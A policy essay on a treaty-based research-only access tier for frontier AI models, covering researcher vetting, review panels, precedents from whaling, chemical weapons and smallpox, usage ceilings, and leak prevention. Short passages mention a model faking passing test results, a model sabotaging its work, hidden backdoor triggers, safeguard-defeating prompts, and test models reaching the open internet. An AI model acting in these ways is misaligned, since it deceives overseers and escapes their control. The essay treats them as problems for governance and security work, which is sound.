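AI companies did their own vetting in 2026, mostly for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. OpenAI created three levels of access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits a known software flaw. The middle level, for defensive work, writes the program and documents it. The top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, can also run the attack against a test server and take it over. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is no smarter than the ordinary model but refuses less, though it still blocks stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

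At launch, GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure who had authority to carry out the attacks they wanted to simulate. From 1 June, individual users at the top access level also needed a login method that resists phishing. The launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Intel. OpenAI has also restricted GPT-Rosalind, its biology research model, to approved users.

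Most of these users are companies that want to protect their own products or sell protection to others. Cisco would fail the DSA's test of independence from commercial interests, but that doesn't matter here, because OpenAI wanted Cisco to fix software and nobody was relying on it for an impartial verdict on GPT-5.5. A research-only tier couldn't simply adopt AI companies' lists of approved customers, because those customers have shown that they can be trusted with a model's abilities but not that they're interested in studying the model itself.

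### Nationality

Governments have restricted access more bluntly than companies have. The US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their public release. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were American. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and said he had found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. If he is right, the ban caused a lot of disruption for very little protection.

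On 26 June OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offered at first only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. This was easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners because the company knew exactly whom to let in. But OpenAI didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had picked them for their security, usefulness or politics. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government approval to become the long-term default.

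Most of the closed models above a cap would probably be American, so a nationality rule like the June directive would turn an international tier into an American one. It would shut out the British government's testers and foreign universities. Read literally, it would also exclude foreign citizens at American universities, and perhaps some of the engineers who built the model. China could respond by barring Americans from its own closed models. Each side would then have a secret programme it described as safety research, and neither could check that the other wasn't using its models to develop weapons or train better models. Admitting foreign researchers would help reassure the other side, and that is a reason to do it even if their science adds little.

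Officials are right to worry, though, that a government can pressure its citizens abroad, especially those with family at home, and that background checks may not reveal it. But nationality is a crude guide to this risk, because anyone can take a bribe and a ban on citizens of a hostile state would also exclude people who fled it. The risk also depends on the project. Asking a model without safeguards to break into a network is much more sensitive than recording its activations as it processes Wikipedia articles.

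The American law on germs has a much narrower nationality rule. It excludes citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. None of the 18 refusals in 2024 was for that reason.

Another approach is to borrow from nuclear inspections. When the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes inspectors for a country, the country can object, and the agency then suggests others. If the country's refusals get in the way of inspections, the matter can go to the agency's board. In a research-only tier, the host's government could likewise object to a named applicant. It would have to give its reasons in private to whoever ran admissions, and someone would count the objections by the applicants' nationality. A country could still keep out a suspected spy, but the counts would show if it was rejecting every Chinese or Iranian applicant.

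### Applicants who fit the rules badly

Some capable safety researchers work alone or in small groups without a university affiliation. The EU's Digital Services Act excludes them from non-public data unless a recognised research organisation takes them on, though that can be a civil society group that does scientific research. The law doesn't require an affiliation for data that is publicly visible on a platform, and Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission rejected X's attempt to demand one. Requiring an institution gives the host someone to hold responsible. Applicants also need time and legal help to apply. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a vicious cycle in which researchers can't get data without funding or funding without data, and warns that independent and early-career researchers suffer most. A research-only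 tier could let an accredited university or non-profit sponsor and supervise independent researchers, much as Britain does with provisional accreditation.

Researchers at competing laboratories include some of the most skilled people in the field, but they would also be the best at recognising a valuable secret. The DSA's independence rule would exclude them. The germ programme does not exclude organisations for seeking profit, and 17% of those registered with it are commercial.

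A compromise would be to admit employees of rivals to teams led by someone else, withhold details of the model's architecture from them, and bar them from working on training for a period afterwards. The host's own staff already know its secrets, so the concern with them is bias, and disclosure may be enough if others can repeat their experiments. The rules would also have to define independence. Many safety groups accept free computing from AI companies, and a strict reading of the European rule might exclude them. The host would provide computing to everybody in a research-only tier, so free computing shouldn't count against an applicant, but a consulting contract or shares should.

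Critics of the host need protection because the host can always reject them out of dislike and cite security. The best evidence comes from X, which decides for itself who may use its public data under the DSA. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data Under the DSA* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission found X accepted 4.7% of requests. X had demanded proof that researchers would use the data only to study systemic risks, which the Commission considered too narrow a reading of the law. None of the DSA's conditions concerns an applicant's opinions. Critics may be biased, but a tier can correct for that more fairly by having a second team repeat their work than by rejecting them.

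Researchers from countries without an AI laboratory have a strong claim to access. A treaty would ask their governments to give up building models above the cap, and those governments would want something in return. The researchers may also notice things that others miss. A team in Nairobi is better placed than one in San Francisco to test whether a model still refuses harmful requests in Swahili. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) that restricting fine-tuning could especially hurt people who rely on a model's ability in less widely used languages.

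The practical obstacle to admitting foreign researchers is the background check, because an FBI search will probably turn up little about someone who has never lived in the United States. Their own government could vouch for them, but some governments would vouch for a spy and refuse to do so for a dissident. The host would have to rely more on employers, published work and references, and might start these applicants on projects with harmless prompts.

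### Laboratory, national agency or international panel

The company that owns the model knows its secrets and weaknesses best and can decide on applications within days, but it may not want to, particularly when the model no longer earns money. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the incentives to manage access well when this conflicts with their duties to shareholders. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last*, cites a tracker of researchers' applications to platforms, in which no application to X had led to direct access. Some applicants faced repeated rounds of questions that appeared to be pre-written. X is an extreme case and has since promised to rebuild its vetting, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given access to evaluators who later criticised them. Still, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes similar complaints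 about platforms in general, including inconsistent vetting and unexplained rejections.

A national agency has legal authority and, unlike a company, can search police and intelligence records. But it answers to one government, and the White House has already cut off British testers once. Europe's regulators are more neutral but have been slow so far.

An international panel would be harder to capture. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare developers, regulators and independent bodies as candidates for sorting models into access tiers. They consider developers fast but unverified, and regulators authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body, with national AI safety institutes classifying models and an international organisation publishing common criteria. Their argument is mostly about classifying models, and choosing who gets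 access is more contentious. Their tiers also fit safety research awkwardly. Alignment research belongs to the middle tier, which covers models below the frontier, while auditors and people who attack models to find flaws get separate access to the strongest ones. A scientist studying how a frontier model keeps track of variables might not qualify as either.

The four schemes below have different kinds of decision-maker and have published at least some figures.

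| Who decides | Scheme | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| The company | X, public data under the DSA | Accepted 4.7% of requests |
| A national regulator | Non-public data under the DSA | 49 applications by May 2026, still under assessment |
| A national security check | US germ laboratories | 18 refusals and 4,210 approvals in 2024 |
| An independent panel | British government data | More than 6,200 researchers accredited in five years |

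These figures aren't directly comparable, because the laboratory in the American scheme has already chosen the applicants, whereas X receives requests from strangers, some of whom may not qualify. Still, the comparison suggests that a scheme can admit thousands of people to sensitive work when the owner of the material doesn't control who is admitted.

No scheme in the table is international, but the British panel would be a reasonable model for an international one. It has an independent chair, at least six independent researchers, at least three people from the departments that supply the data, and a representative of the National Statistician. Members must declare outside interests and step aside from decisions where they have a conflict. An international version could give the host companies a few seats but never a majority, and limit each country's share of seats.

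The British panel has also become fast, with its average review time falling from 19 working days in 2021 to 1.75 in 2025. By then its staff were approving the simpler projects themselves, which made up 55% of the total. An international panel would probably be slower because governments would argue about the hard cases, but most applications should be straightforward.

A tier would probably work best if it divided the job among a panel, national agencies and the host. The panel would publish the criteria and make the decisions, and national agencies would run the record checks and report the results. The host could object only on the two grounds that the DSA allows, adapted to models: that it doesn't have what the researcher wants, or that providing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The panel should also check people separately from projects. Under the DSA, a new member of a research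 team has to make a fresh application, which can take another 80 working days. With separate checks, someone who had already passed could join within a week.

### Reasons and appeals

Refused applicants need to know the reasons so they can correct any mistakes. The DSA requires regulators to give researchers reasons for refusing, and the British panel publishes summaries of the applications it has rejected, with reasons. Security cases are harder, since explaining why an applicant looks like a spy may expose whoever informed on them. A panel member with security clearance could read the secret evidence and check that it supports the refusal. The applicant still wouldn't get a full explanation, but the agency couldn't invent a threat without an outsider seeing the file.

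An appeal should also be able to change the outcome. In Britain, applicants can challenge only the panel's procedure, not its judgement, and the panel's chair sits on the appeals body. That system may be acceptable when a rejected applicant can revise the project and try again, but it would be too weak for someone whom a host or government had rejected personally. All four American appeals in 2024 failed, which is less worrying because whether somebody has a criminal conviction is rarely a matter of opinion.

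Courts can help researchers who are denied access, but slowly and not everywhere. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, sued X in 2024 for data on German elections and lost because it had waited too long. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it free access until the end of June, for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue a platform in the EU country where they are based. A Kenyan researcher rejected by an American laboratory might have no such court, so a treaty would need its own appeals body.

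The treaty should also set deadlines for decisions on access requests. Netzpolitik reports that the Commission treats more than two months as undue delay when platforms handle requests for public data themselves. Regulators get 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to handle more sensitive requests. The public would lose little from such a wait because there would be no launch to prepare for, but it could use up a third of a researcher's one-year grant before the first experiment.

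## What would count as research

Once a panel has accepted a researcher, someone still has to decide whether the proposed work is research. A ban with an exception for research gives anyone who wants to carry on as before a reason to call their work research. Governments have written such exceptions for whaling, chemical weapons and the smallpox virus. The whaling exception failed, while the other two have mostly worked.

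### Whaling: each government issues its own permits

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) lets a commission of member governments set catch limits, and since the mid-1980s the limit for commercial whaling has been zero. But Article VIII lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limit on numbers it "thinks fit". The convention doesn't define scientific research. A scientific committee reviews each permit beforehand, but the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) notes that it can't make a binding assessment. Governments nominate most of the committee's members, and when members disagree, the committee generally doesn't adopt even the majority's view.

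Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987. In 2005 it started a second programme, JARPA II, which raised the yearly target for minke whales from about 400 to about 850 and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The ships killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. They killed 18 fin whales in all and no humpbacks. By 2014 they had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales. Japan sold the meat to help fund the research.

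Australia sued in 2010, and the Court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014. The judges asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, meaning that the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims. They held that the answer couldn't depend simply on the opinion of the government issuing the permit.

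In Australia's case against Japan's whaling programme, the International Court of Justice declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four requirements: clear and achievable aims, appropriate methods (killing whales only where no other method would work), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The court thought these described well-conceived research but did not establish what the term meant in the treaty. It also declined to judge whether Japan's aims were important or its design the best possible. It looked instead at evidence such as how Japan chose its sample sizes, how far the catch fell short of them, and what the programme had published.

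JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. Japan gave little justification for its minke catch target, and its fin and humpback samples were too small to produce useful statistics on at least one central question. It offered no evidence that it had studied whether researchers could get the data without killing whales, and the programme had no end date. Japan had sent its plan to the scientific committee in advance, as the rules required, but the review procedure had no power to stop the programme.

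*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argued that reviewing the design of a research plan was the committee's job, and that the majority contradicted itself by calling the programme scientific research but not "for purposes of" it. The second objection seems weak, because a programme can do real science while killing far more whales than the science needs. The first objection is reasonable, since judges aren't trained in whale biology. But the committee couldn't refuse a permit, so deferring to it would have left the decision with Japan.

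Japan ended JARPA II and then, in late 2015, began a new Antarctic research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's authority. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Chemical weapons: fixed quantities and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows work with toxic chemicals for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection (testing gas masks, for example). The types and quantities have to fit the purpose, so a government can't justify a large stock merely by calling it research. For the most dangerous agents, including sarin and VX, the treaty's Verification Annex sets ceilings:

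| Who holds or makes the agents | Ceiling | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yes |
| One main small-scale facility | Within the national tonne, with limits on the size of its reaction vessels | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
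| Small laboratories, except for protective work | Under 100 g a year | No |

Governments approve their own facilities, much as they do with whaling permits. But each year they have to declare what those facilities made, used and stored, and what they plan to make next. Inspectors from the treaty's international agency then check these declarations on site. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. Nobody has yet used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

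There is no public evidence that any government has built an arsenal under cover of the research exemption. Governments that broke the treaty hid the work. Syria, for instance, used sarin in 2017, four years after joining. The ceilings and inspections therefore appear to keep declared work within bounds, but they can't by themselves reveal a secret programme. The treaty also leaves a gap for small laboratories, even though 100 g of a nerve agent could kill many people. Closing that gap would mean inspecting every university chemistry department.

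### Smallpox: two laboratories and one committee

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), set the smallpox rules through resolutions rather than a treaty. In 1978, when the disease had almost disappeared, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught it and died. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Only two still officially hold the virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia.

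The Assembly had planned to destroy both stocks in 1999, but decided to keep them temporarily for research. A WHO committee of experts reviews each project that would use the live virus, and the two laboratories report their results to it. WHO teams inspect the laboratories' safety about every two years. When the Assembly extended the arrangement in 2002, it required the research to have defined outcomes and time limits. The work has been useful. American regulators approved the drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 after tests that included the live virus.

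The smallpox system has weaknesses. Keeping the virus was meant to be temporary, but it has lasted 27 years because the Assembly keeps postponing the date for destroying it. The committee can't review projects it doesn't hear about, and the register omits stocks that people don't know they have. In 2014, workers clearing a government storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

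### Why two exemptions held

| | Whaling | Chemical weapons | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The government whose nationals do the work | The government where the facility is | A WHO committee |
| Ceiling | That government chooses it | Fixed by treaty | Two laboratories, with no fixed quantity |
| Outside checks | Comments without a veto | Yearly declarations and inspections | Reports on results and regular safety inspections |
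| Result | About 3,600 minke whales killed under JARPA II | No known arsenal built through the exemption | No known escape from either official stock |

Who approves research matters, but it doesn't fully explain why some exemptions held, since governments also approve their own work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both exemptions that held have a limit that the user can't raise alone, and both give outsiders a right to inspect. Japan, by contrast, chose its own limit and then doubled it.

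Three cases can't prove this, and the incentives to break the rules differed between them. Whale meat, unlike smallpox, has buyers, and Australia suggested that a government might kill whales to protect jobs or keep a whaling fleet in business. An over-cap model is more like whaling than smallpox, because its owner could earn money from it and a government could use it for hacking. Rules that were strict enough for smallpox might therefore be too weak for a research-only tier. However, a host can log every use of a model, which is easier than counting whales in the Southern Ocean.

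### What the MIRI draft restricts

A research-only tier might exist alongside limits on AI research like those in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A single invention can undo much of a cap. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- Better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs.
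- Ways to train across scattered computers that would let developers avoid monitoring.
- Advances in making AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would class each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research. They would have to prevent Banned research and couldn't fund, host, teach or publish it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

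The draft does not exempt safety research by name. It encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and its exceptions for safety evaluations apply to training runs, not research. Most safety work would probably still be legal, because Article VIII covers only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Lifting the restrictions would also depend on such work succeeding, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years.

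Alignment researchers often work on training methods. Someone who finds a better way to teach a model to follow instructions has also improved the training of general-purpose AI, whatever the motive. Researchers unsure where the boundary lies could ask the division before starting. An explicit list of permitted safety work would be better, provided the division could remove entries that people abused.

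Scher lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions but leaves open which research to ban. Several would suit a research-only tier, including reviewing research plans in advance, reviewing papers before publication, having an AI check researchers' code, and monitoring what people ask models to do. He cites a finding that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Capability research can therefore use as little compute as safety research, so a compute ceiling won't separate them and someone has to read the research plans.

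### Four projects before a review panel

The Court's test adapts well to over-cap models. A panel would ask whether the project is research and whether its use of the model is reasonable for the stated aim. Japan's failure to consider other ways of getting its data suggests also asking whether a public model or one below the cap would do. The MIRI draft adds the question of whether the result could make AI substantially more powerful.

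**Testing for a dangerous capability.** Testing whether a model can break into a company's network is plainly research, and it has to be done on the model in question. The panel should still ask what decision the result would inform. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He recommends designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers. For a model already in the tier, the result might help decide whether to move it to sealed storage.

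Good evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of a model. Scher and colleagues point out that new prompting methods could make an old model much better at some tasks. An evaluator who finds one has measured the model properly but has also made it more powerful. The draft doesn't make clear whether it would allow this. It doesn't count prompting among the methods used to create frontier models, yet its commentary would ban research that improves the algorithms for running them. A panel could approve the test and decide later whether to publish the prompting method.

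**Studying how the model represents false statements.** An interpretability team might record activations while the model reads a few thousand harmless sentences. The experiment is small and its purpose is clear, so the panel should mostly consider whether the team needs this model. Researchers can already study DeepSeek-R1 through NDIF, and the team could first show the panel what it found there.

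Interpretability researchers often don't know what they will find, so a panel that demanded a precise prediction would reject good work. In the whaling case, experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions but disagreed about how specific a hypothesis had to be. Asking where a model represents falsehood should be specific enough. The panel also can't tell in advance whether the answer will help someone build a better model, so it would have to check again when the team has results.

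Fine-tuning a model to remove a fault poses a problem for the panel because it can also make the model more capable. Suppose a model fakes passing results when it can't get its code to work, and a team wants to train it to stop. The training run would fall far below the draft's reporting threshold, but the model may start solving the tasks instead of cheating.

Nobody outside the tier would use the repaired model, so the project's value is in the method, which other developers could apply to their own models. The panel could require the same capability tests before and after the repair. If scores rose on tasks unrelated to the fault, the panel could treat the method as Controlled research and restrict publication. The comparison would be imperfect, because scores vary between runs and a fault may affect many tasks.

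**Using the model to write research code.** A safety researcher may want the model as an assistant, perhaps to write software for studying a smaller model. The panel should normally refuse, because the model is then a tool rather than the subject of the research. Otherwise anyone with a safety project could use the strongest models for ordinary programming. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction about whaling: Japan could sell meat left over from research, but a government couldn't kill extra whales to fund the research. Code that a model writes during a test is likewise a by-product and doesn't justify running the model.

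Studying a model is hard to separate from using it. For example, to test whether a model can do AI research on its own, researchers have to let it write research code. The panel could require that such tests use only problems people have already solved, and that the host delete the code after scoring.

Some researchers would also say that the tier's best use is speeding up alignment research. Scher and colleagues reject automated alignment research as a reason for a short pause, because they doubt that early systems could solve the hard problems or that people could justifiably trust the work. Their argument is strong against relying on AI to solve alignment, but weaker against letting it help human researchers.

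The better reason to refuse access is that research use is hard to supervise. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. A request to speed up some code may look the same whether the code is for a safety experiment or a more efficient training method. The panel could make an exception for a team that had tried a model below the cap and could show where that model failed.

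### What an application would contain

Nobody has published application rules for a research-only tier, so the proposals below are inferences from the three precedents and the MIRI draft. An application would state:

- The question, and the safety problem or decision that the answer would help with.
- Why a public model or one below the cap won't do, with results from trying one where possible.
- The kinds of access needed, each with a reason.
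- The number of runs, tokens and training operations, with the calculation behind them.
- An end date.
- Any dangerous by-products, such as working attacks, and who will store them.

The end date and the calculation matter most, because JARPA II had no end date and a poorly explained sample size. Projects with harmless prompts and little use of the model could go through a quicker process, much as the chemical treaty exempts small laboratories. Unlike those laboratories, these projects should still appear in the host's records, since logging them takes almost no effort.

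### How to set a usage ceiling

The panel could set a ceiling on a project's tokens based on the number of runs the study needs. A team that suspects a model sabotages its work once in every 1,000 attempts would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At 50,000 tokens per run, that is 150 million tokens. Adding a fifth for mistakes gives a ceiling of 180 million, at which the host's software would stop the project. A team that asked for ten billion would have to explain the difference. The panel should also turn down studies that are too small to answer their question, as Japan's fin whale sample was.

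Training needs a separate limit on total compute across successive runs, which the MIRI draft lacks. A limit of 10^21 FLOP per project would allow 16 fine-tuning runs of a trillion-weight model, at the earlier estimate of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP each.

Even with a limit on each project, total use could add up to something like a commercial service if the panel approved hundreds of projects. The tier would therefore need a yearly limit on the total use of each model, similar to the national limit of one tonne for chemical agents. No evidence exists for choosing the figure, so the first one would be a guess, as Scher and colleagues say of many of their own numbers. A panel could revise the limit after a year of records.

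### What researchers would report

The final report would compare planned use with actual use, as recorded in the host's logs. It would include failed experiments, because otherwise the panel couldn't tell an honest project that found nothing from one that did no research. A lack of publications shouldn't count against a team at first, but it should after several renewals. The panel should finish reviewing one phase before it approves the next. Japan instead settled on larger samples for its JARPA II whaling programme before the final review of the earlier one.

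Researchers would need a way to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident, such as a much cheaper method of training models found during a safety experiment. Article IX of the MIRI draft would have each government set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. The research-only tier could use that channel and should protect people who report promptly, or they will have a reason to keep quiet.

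The same rules should apply to the company that owns the model, because otherwise it could approve its own research, as Japan did under Article VIII of the whaling convention. Enforcement should also be quicker than a lawsuit. Whaling continued for the almost four years that Australia's case took, but a host can end a project's access within minutes if the treaty requires it to act on the panel's decision.

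## Preventing leaks through researchers

A host can end a project's access within minutes, but it can't take back anything a researcher has already copied, memorised or published. The host therefore has to prevent leaks in advance, without making the research impossible.

### What can leak, and how

The host has to protect the weights, large collections of the model's outputs, the developer's training methods, and dangerous findings about the model. The same measure won't protect both the weights and the training methods, because the weights take up about a terabyte and a training method may fit in one sentence.

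The worst leak would be of the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors and poor protection. Somebody presumably uploaded the file on purpose, though, and Meta's approval process couldn't prevent that once researchers had their own copies. The remedy is for the host to keep the weights on its own computers and have researchers run their experiments there.

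Outputs leak through people allowed to query the model. A dishonest researcher could save enough replies to train another model, or a hacker could take over an honest researcher's account. In August 2025 hackers stole login tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, which businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The tokens gave the hackers a trusted partner's access, and they copied large volumes of data. A researcher who can use a model without safeguards would be an even better target. The host can require physical security keys for login, make every account expire when its project ends, and limit how many replies anyone can export.

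People who leave can remember training methods. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train AI. A visiting researcher who reads internal documents or talks to engineers could also learn such secrets. The host can only limit each project to the information it needs and rely on contracts to protect that information.

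Researchers who test safeguards may find a prompt that reliably defeats them, and could leak it by publishing it or storing it carelessly. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that one of Anthropic's contractors had publicly exposed a folder containing guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There was no evidence of misuse, but exposing a working attack in the same way would be serious. Teams should therefore store such findings with the host, tell the developer about flaws before publishing, and let a reviewer check the final paper.

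### The RUSI taskforce on secure access

RUSI, the British security think tank, set up a taskforce to map these risks. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project. Participants and other experts reviewed drafts in early 2026, and RUSI published the report in May. The report covers outside evaluators of closed models, but not government testers or models with public weights.

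The taskforce named seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by adding a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards.
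- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals a login.
- **Access persistence:** access continues after the project has ended.

It then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, "medium" means it helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes little. The table shows six of the kinds of access, with a dash where the taskforce gave no rating.

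| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Altering the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
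| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that altering a model's internals carries the most risk. They call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. The ratings also apply to ordinary evaluations, after which the model may serve millions of customers. A hidden trigger would be much less dangerous in a research-only tier, where the host could give each team its own copy to alter and delete that copy afterwards.

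The taskforce also listed controls for each risk. Companies are responsible for all the technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically and computing environments that don't allow exports. Companies and evaluators share responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures, which include security screening of staff, reviews of session logs and a ban on collecting outputs for distillation. Evaluators aren't solely responsible for any control. The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, although altering a model's internals ranked as the riskiest type of access. The closest control, fine-tuning in an isolated environment, is listed under safety bypass.

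The report recommends that the field agree on common terms for access, perhaps the AL1 to AL3 levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. It also recommends shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and a way for companies to share information about security incidents. RUSI's summary adds that security concerns shouldn't obstruct evaluations that matter for safety. These recommendations are sensible but depend on companies adopting them voluntarily. A treaty could allow a host to keep a model only if it applied the controls.

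### RAND's five levels and where laboratories stand

The best-known scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It describes dozens of ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
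| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report of the rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that their security was far below what they would need against a state such as China.

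Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August risk report, where it wrote that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer did better. According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, OpenAI replied that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, some based on AI. Neither reply contradicts the main finding, so the rating is probably about right even though its sources are anonymous.

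Insiders are the most important leak risk for a research-only tier. A visiting researcher with a desk, a company laptop and colleagues to ask is close to being an insider, and a laboratory that doesn't fully meet SL3 may not stop one who intends to steal the weights. Remote researchers pose less risk because they have no direct access to the weights. A research-only tier could also make insider theft less likely, since the host would no longer need hundreds of employees to develop and sell the model.

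The higher levels require drastic steps. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet that summarised the Financial Times report, lists disconnecting systems from outside networks, strict control over global supply chains and tighter limits on staff access. These steps slow development, and Rosen mentioned their economic cost. That cost would be much smaller for a model that nobody is developing or selling, so an over-cap model could be better protected in the tier than it was as a product.

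If the computers have no outside connection, however, a scientist in Nairobi has to travel to the host. For most models, remote access through an interface with strict limits is probably worth the extra risk. But a state would have a strong reason to try to steal a model that could break into well-defended networks, so for those models researchers should have to come to the computers.

### Remote experiments, secure rooms and shared control

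Most outside evaluators already work remotely, by sending questions through an API. A host that copied the National Deep Inference Fabric's design could extend remote access to experiments on a closed model's internals and accept only operations on an approved list. A researcher with an unusual method would then have to wait for the host to add it to the list.

Secure rooms suit work that needs internal documents or code. OpenAI tried something similar in summer 2026, when it escorted evaluators from METR and Redwood. A secure room makes it hard to remove thousands of pages or a large file, but visitors can still remember the important parts. They also have to do all their work on site.

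Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive action alone. For example, copying the weights to another machine might require one engineer to request it and another to confirm it, using separate security keys. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice, and a hacker would need to take over two accounts. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. The measure should apply mainly to the host's staff, since researchers in the tier could not request a copy. It could also cover riskier research steps, such as switching off a model's classifiers.

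A log of every session can show who caused a leak, though it won't stop one. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that in September 2026 Anthropic used its stored transcripts to find four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. A host that checks its logs only after a scandal will catch a leak months late, so software should compare each project's use with its approved plan every day.

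### Why an egress limit protects weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a secure computing environment in a given time. Anthropic has used one since 2025. Egress limits work well for protecting weights because the files are so large. The trillion-weight model in the university example takes up 1,050 GB. If the host lets out 1 GB a day, a thief would need at least 1,050 days, or nearly three years, to remove the file. Rounding each weight to half a byte would cut this to 525 days, which still gives the host plenty of time to notice.

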